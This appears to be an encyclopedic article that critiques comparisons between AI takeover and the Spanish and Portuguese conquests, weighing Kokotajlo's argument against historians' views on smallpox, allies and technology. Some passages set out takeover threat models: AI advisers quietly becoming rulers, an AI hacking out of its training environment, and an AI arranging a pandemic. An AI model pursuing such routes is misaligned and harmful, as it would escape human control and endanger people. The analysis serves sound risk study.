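# Objections to Conquest and Colonization Analogies in Arguments About AI Risk

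## What the conquest comparison claims about AI

A conquest analogy compares a possible takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) to a historical conquest or colonization. A common example is Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico in 1519 with a few hundred Spanish soldiers and within about two years brought down the Aztec Empire, which ruled over millions. Some writers use such episodes only to help readers picture an unfamiliar danger, while others offer them as evidence that the danger is real. Critics object to the history, to the implied picture of AI, or to the politics of casting machines as colonizers.

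### Takeover and misalignment

In an AI takeover, one or more AI systems would gain lasting control over humanity against its will. Most people who take this idea seriously start with misaligned AI, which pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. They then ask what would happen if such a system were also a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a classic AI textbook, explained the worry in a 2020 podcast interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*. Engineers usually build an AI system by giving it an objective to achieve, and people are bad at stating objectives in full. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved when his wish was granted. Russell imagines a machine whose only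 objective is to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level. Human economic activity produces the gas, so the simplest solution is to get rid of the humans. If the designers add a rule against killing, the machine might instead run a decades-long social media campaign to convince people that having children is immoral. Russell expects that each time someone rules out one such scenario, another will turn up.

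The danger in this story comes from a machine that is very good at a badly specified job, not from ill will. Russell sees no reason why great capability should by itself make a machine favour human beings over, say, Antarctic krill, which are far more numerous. He adds that chimpanzees have good reason to worry about human intelligence, and that it is hard to find a case in nature of a weaker species keeping control over a stronger one.

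Others in the field find this unconvincing. Boaz Barak, also a computer scientist, replied to the Midas story in *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them*, published on Windows on Theory in 2023. He argues that pursuing an imperfect proxy for the real goal is one of the most familiar problems in machine learning, and that engineers have many kinds of remedies for it, some as simple as adjusting one setting. He also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single scale on which AI will pass humans as humans passed chimpanzees, and expects a long period in which people and machines each do better at different things. The disagreement is still open, and the worry has prominent backers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco organization, published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included several scientists and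 Bill Gates, according to Francisco Lobo's *The Silicon Conquistadors*. The signatures are evidence of concern but do not replace the argument.

### Columbus, aliens and conquistadors

The most famous remark of this kind was about aliens, not AI. In April 2010 the British physicist Stephen Hawking said in a Discovery Channel documentary that if aliens came to Earth, "the outcome would be much as when Columbus landed in America", which had gone badly for the people already living there. This wording comes from the ABC News report by Heussner (2010), *Stephen Hawking*; the news agency UPI (2010) printed a slightly different version. National Geographic (2018) quotes Hawking as saying in a 2016 documentary that meeting an advanced civilization "could be like Native Americans encountering Columbus". The change from "would" to "could" is important because the later remark claims only that such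 an outcome is possible.

Hawking's warnings about AI came separately from his 2010 remark about aliens. Livio (2015), in *Intelligent Machines*, sets that remark beside Hawking's 2014 statement that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Hawking came closest in these years to joining the two themes in a 2014 essay for The Independent, written with Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They asked whether humanity, told by a superior alien civilization that it would arrive in a few decades, would just tell it to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on. They thought the world was treating AI in more or less this way. The passage does not mention Columbus, so a writer who quotes the 2010 line in an argument about AI has carried it over from another subject.

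In Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), as Time retells it, a superior alien civilization emails humanity to say it will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. The joke is about humanity's negligence and doesn't cover what the aliens do after landing. In the interview with Carroll, Russell spoke of species instead, and urged people not to "cede control to a more powerful species if we can help it".

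In their chapter on politics in *Genesis*, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (2024) write that AI, now arriving "on our proverbial shores", is "like the conquistadors, triggering whispers both of excitement and of mistrust". Henry Kissinger had been US secretary of state, and Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt had been senior executives at Microsoft and Google. The sentence describes only how people greet a newcomer, but according to a blog summary, survival8's *Politics (Ch.4)* (2026), the chapter opens with Cortés taking the emperor Montezuma captive and ruling through him.

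Readers have interpreted the passage differently. The reviewer in Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024), who found the book vague overall, takes it to mean that humanity is as prepared for AI as the Aztecs were for the Spanish. Lobo quotes the sentence and goes much further, describing humans as no less vulnerable than the Aztecs or the Māori were just before contact, and as a species that its own creation may be about to subjugate. His version already includes a difference that complicates the analogy, since the Aztecs did not create the Spanish.

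People compare AI to aliens much more often than to conquerors. *AI is Like…*, a review of 55 analogies for AI and their effects on policy, includes aliens but not conquerors in its summary list. Conquest tends to come up as part of the alien comparison, as the story people already know about what superior visitors do. The link between aliens and conquest is old. H. G. Wells's Martians invaded England in *The War of the Worlds* more than a century before Hawking spoke. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2020 post on Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque is a much fuller attempt to argue from real conquests to AI.

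### How an argument by analogy works

*AI is Like…* defines an analogy as a comparison between two things that are not literally alike, "with a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". Someone making a predictive analogy finds features that a new case shares with a case whose outcome is known, and infers from them that the new case will, or may, end the same way.

Someone making the conquest analogy might compare the arrival of AI to the conquest of Mexico between 1519 and 1521. In both cases, the argument goes, a small group of newcomers has better tools or skills of some kind and aims that conflict with those of the people already there, whose society has never dealt with anything like them. The conclusion is that an AI system in that position could end up in charge.

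The main difficulty is choosing which features to compare. A shared feature supports the conclusion only if it helped cause the outcome in the known case. Cortés and a modern chatbot both know Spanish, for example, but that similarity doesn't support a conclusion about AI risk. A technological advantage like that of the Spanish makes an AI a closer match only if Spanish weapons decided the war. An argument about AI can therefore depend on why the Spanish won in sixteenth-century Mexico.

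The comparison also assumes that an AI would have aims like those of Cortés, who arrived wanting gold and land. His story may help to show whether a party with such aims could succeed, but it cannot show whether an AI would have them. Russell and Barak disagree about this, the question of misalignment.

A disanalogy is a difference between two things that weakens a conclusion drawn from comparing them. For example, you might expect tomatoes to thrive on your balcony because they thrive on your neighbour's. That conclusion is weaker if her balcony faces south and yours faces north, but not if her pots are a different colour. A critic who lists ways in which AI is unlike a Spanish soldier therefore still has to show that the differences affect who wins.

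An existence proof is a real case that shows something is possible, but not how often it happens. If one ninety-year-old finishes a marathon, then some people of that age can finish marathons, though perhaps hardly any could.

Showing that something will probably happen takes more cases than showing that it can happen. A reference class is the full set of past cases to which someone assigns a new one. For example, a couple wondering how long their new kitchen will take might look at every kitchen their builder has fitted. The base rate is the share of cases in that class that had a given outcome, so if 30 of the builder's 100 kitchens ran late, the base rate of lateness is 30 per cent. Selection bias is the error of including cases because of how they turned out, which the couple would make if they asked only customers who had posted angry reviews.

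The choice of reference class can matter more than the count of cases within it. When Hawking made his Columbus remark, the website Centauri Dreams (2010) objected that "we have only one example to work with, our own". Human history contains many meetings between a society and a better-equipped one, but none with entirely different beings. Someone who classes the arrival of aliens or AI with encounters between human societies therefore has many cases to count, while someone who insists on encounters between humans and a non-human intelligence has almost none. The Neanderthals might qualify, though in that case modern humans were the newcomers. Lobo notes that many scientists think the Neanderthals died out after coming into contact with our species some 40,000 years ago. One doubtful case is not enough to establish a base rate, so people who use the conquest analogy have to take their base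 rates from human history, and they owe readers a reason to think those rates apply to AI.

### Illustration, possibility and likelihood

A speaker who brings up Columbus or Cortés may be doing one of three things, and often does not say which.

The speaker may be using the comparison to illustrate an idea. Russell's out-of-office reply, for example, is a vivid version of a complaint about lack of preparation that he could have made without mentioning aliens. Despite his doubts, Barak calls metaphors valuable "intuition pumps" on Windows on Theory and uses them in his own teaching, but he prefers claims of the form "this aspect of AI is like X" to the claim that AI is like X. An illustration can still mislead, because it can change people's opinions without giving them new facts. *AI is Like…* describes a 2011 experiment on attitudes to crime. Participants who read of crime as a "beast" recommended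 law-and-order measures, while those who read of it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures modelled on public health, though a smaller majority of them still favoured law and order. Words like "conquistador" and "assistant" probably influence opinions about AI in a similar way.

A speaker may also use the conquest to show only that a takeover is possible. One case is enough to refute the claim that a few newcomers could never overpower millions of people on their own ground. But that case involves human expeditions, so a writer who extends it to AI must still argue that no difference between the two undermines the comparison. Barak accepts that some future AI will resemble an individual creature with goals of its own, but he doubts that the image of a new species will fit all powerful AIs, or even most of them. An argument that a takeover could happen may need only some of them to fit.

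A single famous conquest is not enough to support an estimate of how likely a takeover is, because it provides neither a base rate nor any other reason to think the bad outcome is typical. Hawking needed that kind of support in 2010, when he said that if aliens came, things "would" go badly. He needed much less in 2016, when he said "could" instead.

An objection can therefore defeat one use of the analogy without affecting the others. Suppose a historian showed that twenty expeditions failed for every one that succeeded as Cortés's did (the figure is invented). Nobody could then treat Cortés as typical, and an estimate based on his case alone would be unreliable. The existence proof would still hold, because one success is enough to show that a small force can take power from a large population. Russell's joke would also be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on any expedition. Conversely,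 a speaker might stop using the image after accepting that the destruction of Indigenous societies is an ugly thing to use as a teaching aid, but that objection provides no evidence about whether such a takeover is possible.

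## The argument from Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

Daniel Kokotajlo has made the most detailed case that uses conquest as evidence about AI, and much of the criticism is aimed at him. In 2020 he worked with AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, and he later led the team that wrote AI 2027, a widely read scenario about the arrival of superintelligence. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) recounted three European conquests of the early sixteenth century to answer the view that an AI would have to be stronger than the rest of the world combined before it could take over. He concluded that takeover by a small AI, one that starts with few resources, is less implausible than people sometimes think.

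His historical claim is that it is "occasionally possible" for a small force to conquer large parts of the world quickly. He uses the three conquests as an existence proof and doesn't estimate how often this is possible. He also limits his conclusion about AI to "mildly favorable circumstances".

### The three conquests

In Kokotajlo's account, Cortés landed in Yucatán in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer the Aztec Empire. He destroyed his ships so that his men could not retreat. On the way to the capital, Tenochtitlan, an island city of more than 200,000, he fought some of the peoples he met and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor received him warily. Cortés took him hostage in his own palace and ruled the city through him.

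Cortés had no legal authority for any of this, and a Spanish force twice the size of his own soon landed to arrest him. He left 200 men to guard the emperor, marched to the coast, beat the newcomers in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile the people of Tenochtitlan had begun to rebel. According to Kokotajlo, in July 1520 the Spaniards murdered the emperor and fought their way out of the city at night, with heavy losses.

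The Spaniards found shelter in Tlaxcala, a city hostile to the Aztecs, and from there Cortés launched a general uprising. Some city-states joined him, some stayed loyal to Tenochtitlan and some changed sides, while smallpox killed many people in every camp. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannons, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous allies for the final assault in May 1521. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. On these figures, the Spaniards made up at most slightly more than 1 per cent of the attackers.

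Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. The Inca Empire was much bigger than the Aztec one, but it was in the middle of a civil war and a devastating plague. The emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother. He let Pizarro approach because Pizarro promised he came in peace, with gifts and useful information. At their meeting the Spaniards fired on the emperor's retinue and seized him. His other forces in the area backed away. Kokotajlo thinks this was probably because the new weapons confused them and they feared for the emperor's life.

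For months Pizarro gave the Incas orders through their captured emperor. Then he killed the emperor, allied with some of the Inca generals and took the capital, Cuzco, where the Spanish governed through puppet rulers. One of them, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but failed to retake Cuzco. The conquistadors also fought a civil war among themselves. Kokotajlo dates complete Spanish dominance to 1572, forty years after Pizarro arrived, so "quickly" describes the capture of the emperor better than the conquest as a whole.

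Afonso de Albuquerque, the "Afonso" of the post's title, was a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean, which then carried most of the world's trade. In 1506, eight years after Europeans first reached that ocean by sailing round Africa, he helped the king of Portugal plan to seize the ocean's strategic ports and shut out other traders. Kokotajlo says he had done this by 1513. Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had. Like them, he fought much larger forces and depended on local allies. His enemies had gunpowder, and in several battles they had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and cannons were better, but not dramatically. He adds that ships alone cannot explain the victories, because Albuquerque also fought many battles on land.

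Albuquerque's case is valuable to the argument because neither plague nor civil war played a part in his success. But he achieved less than Cortés and Pizarro. Kokotajlo notes that Albuquerque wanted to hold ports and did not set out to conquer whole empires, yet elsewhere in the post counts him among the conquerors of "three separate empires". That leaves the post with two examples of a small force taking control of an entire society, both from the Americas.

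### Technology and cunning

Kokotajlo attributes the victories to two advantages, technology and what he calls "strategic and diplomatic cunning". He thinks technology mattered but was not enough. Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and the Incas, but armoured men could still die and gunpowder was scarce. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk he gave in June 2020, he added that the Spaniards' guns took two minutes to reload and that they mostly fought with swords. He said many of them swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also rejects the legend that the Aztecs and Incas took the invaders for gods.

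Kokotajlo argues that equipment was not enough. He asks readers to suppose that Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it expertly and left. They would have known the country far better than Cortés did, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would have taken over Mexico. Perhaps they could have done it under an exceptional commander, but he finds it too much of a coincidence that one small region produced so many exceptional commanders at once. He therefore looks for an advantage that ordinary commanders from that region could have shared.

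His answer, which he calls a "non-expert guess", is experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés, the Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, and the Portuguese had spent generations taking ports and building forts around Africa. These men had a good idea of which promises they could break, which outrages people would put up with and how to win allies. The rulers they met had no comparable experience and often misjudged them. The Incas did not foresee that Pizarro would kidnap their emperor, and then assumed that the emperor would be safe as long as they cooperated.

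A weakness of the thought experiment is that the 500 warriors would lack both the Spaniards' experience and Cortés's standing as the apparent envoy of a distant king. Kokotajlo concedes that claiming to represent a large state may have been crucial in getting Cortés and Pizarro their first audiences. If the warriors failed, it would be unclear whether they had needed the experience or the apparent royal backing.

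In the talk he also described how a small advantage can grow. Military takeover, he said, is "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror wins one fight, gains allies, and uses them in the next, so he never has to defeat everyone at once. A defeated rival may become an ally, and some rivals join without a fight. People also prefer to back whoever they expect others to back, a choice game theorists call a Schelling point. If this is right, the 500 Spaniards were the core of a growing coalition, and comparing their number with the millions they came to rule is a poor guide to how the war went.

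### The four lessons

Kokotajlo lists four handicaps that did not prevent conquest. The first is having only a tiny share of the world's resources. He estimates that Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had. This figure is loose, because 500 men would be between 1/160 and 1/600 of the Aztec army by his own estimates for 1521, but the imbalance is enormous either way. The Aztecs could also recruit and resupply at home, while Cortés was far from any supplies. Spain and Portugal sent reinforcements, but neither came close to committing its full strength, so Kokotajlo sees the conquests as something like private groups conquering states.

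He also concludes that a moderate lead in technology and cunning can be enough, since the conquistadors were "only human" and their enemies were clever too.

The third handicap is ignorance. Cortés set out after hearing rumours of a rich empire, less than three decades after Spaniards first learned of the Americas. He knew little about the weapons or tactics he would face, yet two years later he ruled the empire. Pizarro and Albuquerque started with better information but still had to find out on the spot who held power locally and who was at odds with whom.

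The last and least explained of the four lessons concerns the Europeans' disunity, which Kokotajlo says astonishes him. Cortés had to fight the army that came to arrest him, and Pizarro's men fought each other in the middle of the conquest. Albuquerque fought Portuguese traitors, captured the port of Malacca against a rival's orders and eventually lost his position to political manoeuvres at home. Ambitious local rulers could in principle have exploited these quarrels, as the Europeans exploited local ones, and Kokotajlo asks why none managed it. He partly credits the Europeans' cunning but attributes most of the answer to "other things", suggesting only that the Europeans were united in the ways that mattered.

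All four are claims about history, and so is the explanation behind them. Historians can dispute them without knowing anything about computers.

### From the conquistadors to AI

Kokotajlo then pairs each lesson with a separate claim about AI. Because the conquerors relied on diplomacy, he suggests that people should stop picturing a war of humans against robots. He imagines humans who take advice from AI systems defeating humans who don't. By the end, the advisers have "somehow" become the real rulers, and they use the humans who obey them to put down rebellions by those who don't. The Tlaxcalans, who helped defeat the Aztecs and then found the Spanish in charge of the whole region, are the closest historical counterpart to the winning humans.

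The word "somehow" stands in for an explanation of the hardest step in this scenario. Cortés commanded his own soldiers throughout the war, and they could seize an emperor in his palace. An adviser with no soldiers depends on people continuing to follow its advice after they notice where it is leading. Kokotajlo does not explain how the advisers would get past that point, so the scenario is best read as a suggestion about what a takeover might look like.

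The second lesson leads him to argue that an AI would not need fantastic inventions such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots, and that better software might be enough. He lists programs that fly military drones, aim anti-missile defences, break into computer networks, analyse intelligence and produce propaganda. In Kokotajlo's talk, the example is a rifle that fires only when its computer calculates that the bullet will hit. The AI would also not need to be able to persuade anyone of anything, only to have the sort of edge in cunning over its opponents that Cortés had over his.

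Kokotajlo argues that the conquistadors' cunning came from experience, not innate talent. He acknowledges that an AI would presumably have no experience of taking over a world, but replies that greater intelligence might bring the same benefits. It might, but the three conquests provide no evidence for that, since on his account the winners were experienced, not unusually intelligent.

He also argues that if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, his conclusion becomes stronger, because they won with even less. This works only if nothing else replaces cunning in the explanation. If epidemics or luck made the difference, the conquests would support his conclusion about AI only if an AI could expect similar help.

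Kokotajlo also applies the second lesson to a "slow takeoff", in which AI improves gradually and people control most of the many AI systems around them. Even then, he argues, an AI only somewhat better than the others might take over. He imagines an AI that realizes it is in a training environment and hacks its way out, knowing only a few general facts about its makers. Like Cortés, he argues, it could be dangerous despite its ignorance if it learned and reasoned well. He infers from the conquistadors' quarrels that AI systems could conquer the world while competing fiercely with one another, because he expects them to coordinate well.

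The post does not argue that an AI would want to take over, only that one might succeed.

### Caveats and edits

Kokotajlo opened the post by saying that he was not a historian, had not investigated the cases in detail and was still uncertain how the conquistadors had conquered so much so fast. He invited corrections, and wrote that even if he was right, one set of historical cases "doesn't prove anything about AI, even if it is suggestive". He called the conquistadors successful only in the sense that they achieved their goals, not that they did good. He had first heard of Albuquerque on the day he wrote the post, while looking for a third example, but he denied cherry-picking his cases.

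Readers soon objected that he had underrated disease. In response, he added a condition to his claim that small forces can sometimes conquer large regions: "In times of chaos & disruption, at least." For AI this would be a real concession, because the conquests would then be a warning mainly about a world already in turmoil, or about an AI able to cause turmoil. Without the condition, the warning would also apply to stable, healthy societies.

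He later withdrew the condition in a second edit, writing that he had read "three giant history books on the subject" and that his original claims were correct. The copy of AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* on the discussion forum LessWrong includes another correction, which weakens one of his claims. He had written that the Spanish broke their treaties when they took power over their Indigenous allies, but he was no longer sure this was true. The Spanish did come to dominate the region, but he did not know what the treaties had promised. This matters for anyone who wants to use the episode as a model of an AI betraying its human partners.

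In a review on the same LessWrong page, Kokotajlo said he had read only Wikipedia articles before writing the post. After reading the three books, he thought the post had "held up very well" and that the objection about disease seemed "pretty wrong". He was judging his own argument, and the edit doesn't name the books. One work he consulted was the nineteenth-century historian William Prescott's account of the conquests of Mexico and Peru. Specialists have since moved a long way from Prescott, as the title of a recent essay, *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, suggests. The essay credits Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* with continuing to shape research on conquests across the Americas.

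## Disease, allies and technology in the Spanish victories

Kokotajlo's argument depends on the claim that a few hundred Europeans brought down two empires because they had moderately better technology and more cunning. His critics explain the victories differently. Smallpox killed millions, Indigenous armies did most of the fighting, and Spanish steel, ships and know-how came from thousands of years of Eurasian history. None of this requires the Spaniards to have been more intelligent than the Aztecs or the Incas. If the critics are right, the conquests are weak evidence about a machine whose main advantage over people would be its intelligence.

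### The 2020 exchange over disease

Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting, objected soon after Kokotajlo's post that disease was the main cause of the Spanish victories. Kokotajlo replied that no epidemic had helped Albuquerque take his ports in the Indian Ocean. He also argued that even a terrible epidemic changes the odds less than people assume. If disease destroyed 90 per cent of the strength of the Aztecs and the Incas, then by his reckoning the conquistadors overcame odds of about 1,000 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

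A ratio of 10,000 to 1 makes sense only if it compares the invaders with everyone in the empire, such as 500 men against five million people. In a discussion of his talk, Kokotajlo wrote that, from a list of each side's assets, he would have expected the Spaniards to cope with a force perhaps ten times their size. A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would still be a hundred times his guess.

Barnett answered that a society that loses 90 per cent of its people collapses rather than just shrinking. An army can lose men and fight on with fewer units, but most people in a society depend on the work of others. The survivors have lost most of the farmers who fed them and most of the officials who could call up soldiers.

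Barnett also objected to a thought experiment in which Kokotajlo asked readers to imagine that no disease had struck, but that the two empires had a tenth of their people and were in the middle of a civil war. Kokotajlo said the Spaniards would still have won. Barnett asked why the civil war should remain in the scenario once the disease was removed. With the war included, he thought, the thesis became that a well-coordinated group with slightly better tools can take over a civilization in complete disarray. He called this reasonable but not very informative, because AI may not arrive in such a world. If it does, he thought, people should perhaps worry more about whatever caused the disarray. He also thought Albuquerque's case was too different from the other two to reveal much about AI takeover, and he suggested a broad survey of military campaigns instead.

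Kokotajlo said the conversation had made him less confident, and he added the condition about chaos and disruption that he later withdrew. He did not think the condition weakened his argument much, because Cortés and Pizarro needed local factions willing to join an outsider against the ruling power, and ordinary wars and rebellions also produce such factions. He also suggested that an AI could perhaps arrange a pandemic that would help it.

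Both men were arguing about a population loss of around 90 per cent. Some estimates for the whole sixteenth century are that high, but most of those deaths probably came after Tenochtitlan fell in 1521.

### When smallpox reached Mexico

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519, before smallpox reached the Mexican mainland. According to the medical review *Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention*, the disease had been in Cuba since 1518. An infected African slave brought it to Mexico in 1520 with the force that the governor of Cuba sent against Cortés under Pánfilo de Narváez. Smallpox took five months to travel from the coast to the capital. Narváez landed around April, so it probably reached Tenochtitlan around September, after the inhabitants had thrown the Spaniards out.

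Disease therefore played no part in Cortés's first entry into the city. Kokotajlo gave this a good deal of weight. He wrote down predictions before reading Prescott's history and graded them afterwards. He concluded that Cortés would have had a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without smallpox, and possibly better than 50 per cent. One of his reasons was that, before the disease arrived, Cortés had ruled all Mexico for several months, until his own men provoked a revolt by massacring nobles at a festival.

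Camilla Townsend, in *Burying the White Gods* (2003), gives reasons to doubt that Cortés ruled anything between November and May. The main source for the claim that he did is his own letter to the king of Spain. He had launched his expedition without permission, and the king could lawfully annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that he won in a just war. Cortés therefore needed Montezuma to have submitted early, so that the later revolt would count as treason. Yet he sent no news of his triumph to anyone during those months, although he had men who could build ships. His letter describes the emperor as a prisoner at one moment and in control at the next. One of his captains recalled that nobody could go a musket-shot from their quarters without permission. The Spaniards had one translator and depended on the city for food.

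Townsend thinks Cortés was an honoured guest for most of this time and probably put Montezuma in irons only in April 1520, when Narváez arrived with a larger army and Cortés had nothing left to lose. If she is right, Kokotajlo loses his best evidence for a conquest without disease. On her account, a small band lived safely in a city of a quarter of a million people while its hosts allowed it, then seized the ruler and fled less than three months later. Between 400 and 600 Spaniards and at least a thousand Tlaxcalans died in the retreat.

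The order of events fits Barnett's view quite well, since Cortés lost before the epidemic and won after it. But in the ten months between his flight and the final assault, he also gained reinforcements, recruited enormous allied armies and built a fleet for the lake around the city. A single before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of smallpox from the effects of these changes.

The number of deaths by 1521 is a problem for both men. The medical review estimates that smallpox killed 5 to 8 million people within six months, between a fifth and a third of the 25 million alive before the Spanish occupation. *Megadrought and Megadeath in 16th Century Mexico* (Acuna-Soto, Stahle and colleagues, 2002) gives the same death toll for smallpox and counts another 7 to 17 million deaths from epidemics that began in 1545 and 1576. It attributes these to haemorrhagic fevers carried by rodents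 and made worse by drought. The estimates are rough, and their upper ends add up to the entire original population, but they place much of the catastrophe a generation or more after the fall of Tenochtitlan.

A loss of a fifth to a third would cut Kokotajlo's odds from 10,000 to 1 to somewhere between 7,000 and 8,000 to 1. Kokotajlo conceded far more to Barnett than he needed to. Barnett's picture of a collapsed society fits Mexico in the 1580s better than in 1521. Another medical review, *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization, from Pandemics to Even Our Genomes*, gives a steeper estimate, putting the population of Mexico in 1531 at a third of its level before contact, but that is ten years after Tenochtitlan fell.

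An epidemic that kills a quarter of the people can still decide a war, particularly if it kills their leaders. Smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, who had succeeded Montezuma. The first review argues that his death and that of a chief called Mexixcatl demoralized the Aztecs and allowed a quick conquest. But Mexixcatl was a lord of Tlaxcala, so his death was a loss to Cortés's side. Townsend notes that one can argue that disease weakened both the Mexica, as the people of Tenochtitlan called themselves, and the Spaniards' Indigenous allies, and was "thus" not "determinant". The Spaniards were largely immune, but they were a tiny part of their own army.

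Medical writers tend to side with Barnett. *Emergence of epidemic diseases* calls smallpox "the pivotal factor" in Cortés's victory. The claim comes from a short historical passage in a medical review and relies on Bernal Díaz, a conquistador who wrote his memoir in the 1560s. Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* gives Barnett better but only partial support. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall lists epidemic disease first among five factors, but attributes the outcome to their combination rather than to one main cause.

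### The epidemic in the Inca Empire

Much less is certain about Peru. In the usual account, smallpox arrived in the 1520s, before the Spaniards, and killed the emperor Huayna Capac, whose sons then fought over the throne. Pizarro arrived near the end of that war. Kokotajlo, following Prescott, also argued that the disease helped Pizarro by reducing the number of Inca soldiers and starting the civil war.

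Nobody has identified the disease with certainty, and there is little evidence for its route. To reach the Incas before Pizarro did, smallpox probably had to pass through the region that the Spaniards later called New Granada, roughly modern Colombia. A 2021 letter to a medical journal, *Comment on the article “With regard to the bicentennial of the independence of Colombia”*, dates the first smallpox epidemic there to 1558, when it killed more than 40,000 people. That fits badly with a wave in the 1520s, but no Spaniard had explored the interior by then, so an earlier epidemic could have passed through unrecorded. Jason Dyck, reviewing eight recent histories in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, notes that few contemporaries left any account of the last days of Inca rule. Spaniards who had not taken part in the conquest wrote most of the printed ones.

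Barnett had spoken of losses of 60 to 90 per cent. For the Incas, *Microorganisms as Shapers of Human Civilization* gives a population of about 10 million in 1532 and 8.3 million in a census of 1548 to 1553, a fall of 17 per cent over some twenty years of invasion, rebellion and fighting among the Spaniards. The review attributes the Inca defeat to disease, but by its own figures the country was still well populated. Pizarro's 168 soldiers would have faced odds of about 60,000 to 1, counting the whole population. The figures start in 1532, so they don't cover deaths before he arrived.

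In Peru, the most plausible effect of disease was political. It may have killed an emperor and set his sons against each other, which is the disarray Barnett pointed to. Kokotajlo can reply that emperors also die of other causes, and that their sons fight over the succession in those cases too.

### The armies that did the fighting

By Kokotajlo's figures for the final assault on Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards made up between 0.5 and 1.2 per cent of their own side, depending on how many Indigenous warriors fought with them. His estimates of the two armies are so wide that either could have outnumbered the other by more than two to one, but neither army faced odds of 10 to 1, let alone 10,000 to 1.

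The Spaniards also relied on local forces in Guatemala and Peru. Pedro de Alvarado entered highland Guatemala in 1524 with thousands of Nahuas, central Mexicans who shared a language with the Aztecs. The book on Guatemala that Dyck reviews describes that conquest as "much (and at times more) an Indigenous enterprise as a Spanish one". When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, fewer than 1,000 Andeans sided with the Spaniards at first. Their number passed 4,000 after two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides.

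Restall writes that Indigenous people saw the conquest as a civil war among themselves, in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part. In a 2021 afterword, he criticized his own phrase "native allies" because it puts the Spaniards at the centre, when local leaders had often forged the alliances. Stefan Rinke, whose history of Tenochtitlan Dyck also covers, treats the fall of the city as the end of a larger Mesoamerican war. In his account, the Tlaxcalans joined the Spaniards for their own ends. Dyck considers the question of how a handful of Spaniards beat huge empires misleading, and says writers have asked it for most of five centuries because the conquistadors framed the story that way.

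Kokotajlo models takeover as a process of gaining allies and never claimed that the Spaniards won alone, so the size of the allied armies does not undermine his argument. Historians dispute who was using whom in the alliance. If Cortés was in charge, his story resembles an AI that gathers human followers. If the Tlaxcalans were in charge until 1521, the closer parallel is a human faction that uses a powerful AI to defeat its rivals and later discovers that the AI threatens it too. Kokotajlo's scenario of advisers who become rulers is closer to the second account, although his lessons about small forces assume the first.

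The size of the allied armies does not explain how the Spaniards, the junior partner, ended up ruling, because their allies kept those armies after Tenochtitlan fell. A reader told Kokotajlo that in a sense the Spanish had conquered much less than people imagine, since they left local elites in place and controlled few people directly for a long time. Kokotajlo replied that there is a window of opportunity to resist, and that the newcomers have conquered once nobody has a realistic chance of expelling them, even if the worst takes a century to arrive. This is a sensible way to think about AI, but it means that the important date may not be the fall of the capital. The Kaqchikel Maya in Guatemala allied with Alvarado in 1524, saw the danger and turned against the Spaniards within months, and rose again between 1533 and 1535, but did not manage to expel them.

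### How large the lead in technology was

Townsend answers the question about the junior partner with technology. She accepts that the Spaniards would have starved or died in battle without Indigenous help, but argues that Spanish equipment kept the allies on their side. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés at first. He wrote that he burned more than ten of their villages, one with over 3,000 houses, while no warriors were there to defend them. He then guarded his own camp day and night so that they could not do the same to him. The Tlaxcalans sued for peace. On this reading, they allied with him partly by choice and partly because of terror that only the Spaniards could inflict.

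She describes the military gap as a "huge divide". Crossbow bolts and arquebus balls went through cotton armour, and Spanish lancers on horseback could force a path through a crowd. Aztec archers could shoot six times as fast as a man with a blunderbuss, but their arrows did little against metal. When Cortés returned to the attack after his expulsion, several weeks and many battles passed before he lost a man. That detail comes from his own letters, which he wrote to impress a king. But the heavy Spanish losses of 1520 happened on narrow causeways and in gorges, where horses were of little use, which fits her view that the army was nearly unbeatable only on open ground.

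After reading Prescott, Kokotajlo ranked horses first among the Spaniards' technologies, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that the small warships Cortés built for the lake were extremely important and perhaps necessary. He and Townsend largely agree about which equipment mattered but disagree about how big the advantage was. Kokotajlo thinks it was modest, partly because many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cotton armour. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because cotton may have been good enough against the stone-tipped arrows the Spaniards faced and still have been useless against a crossbow.

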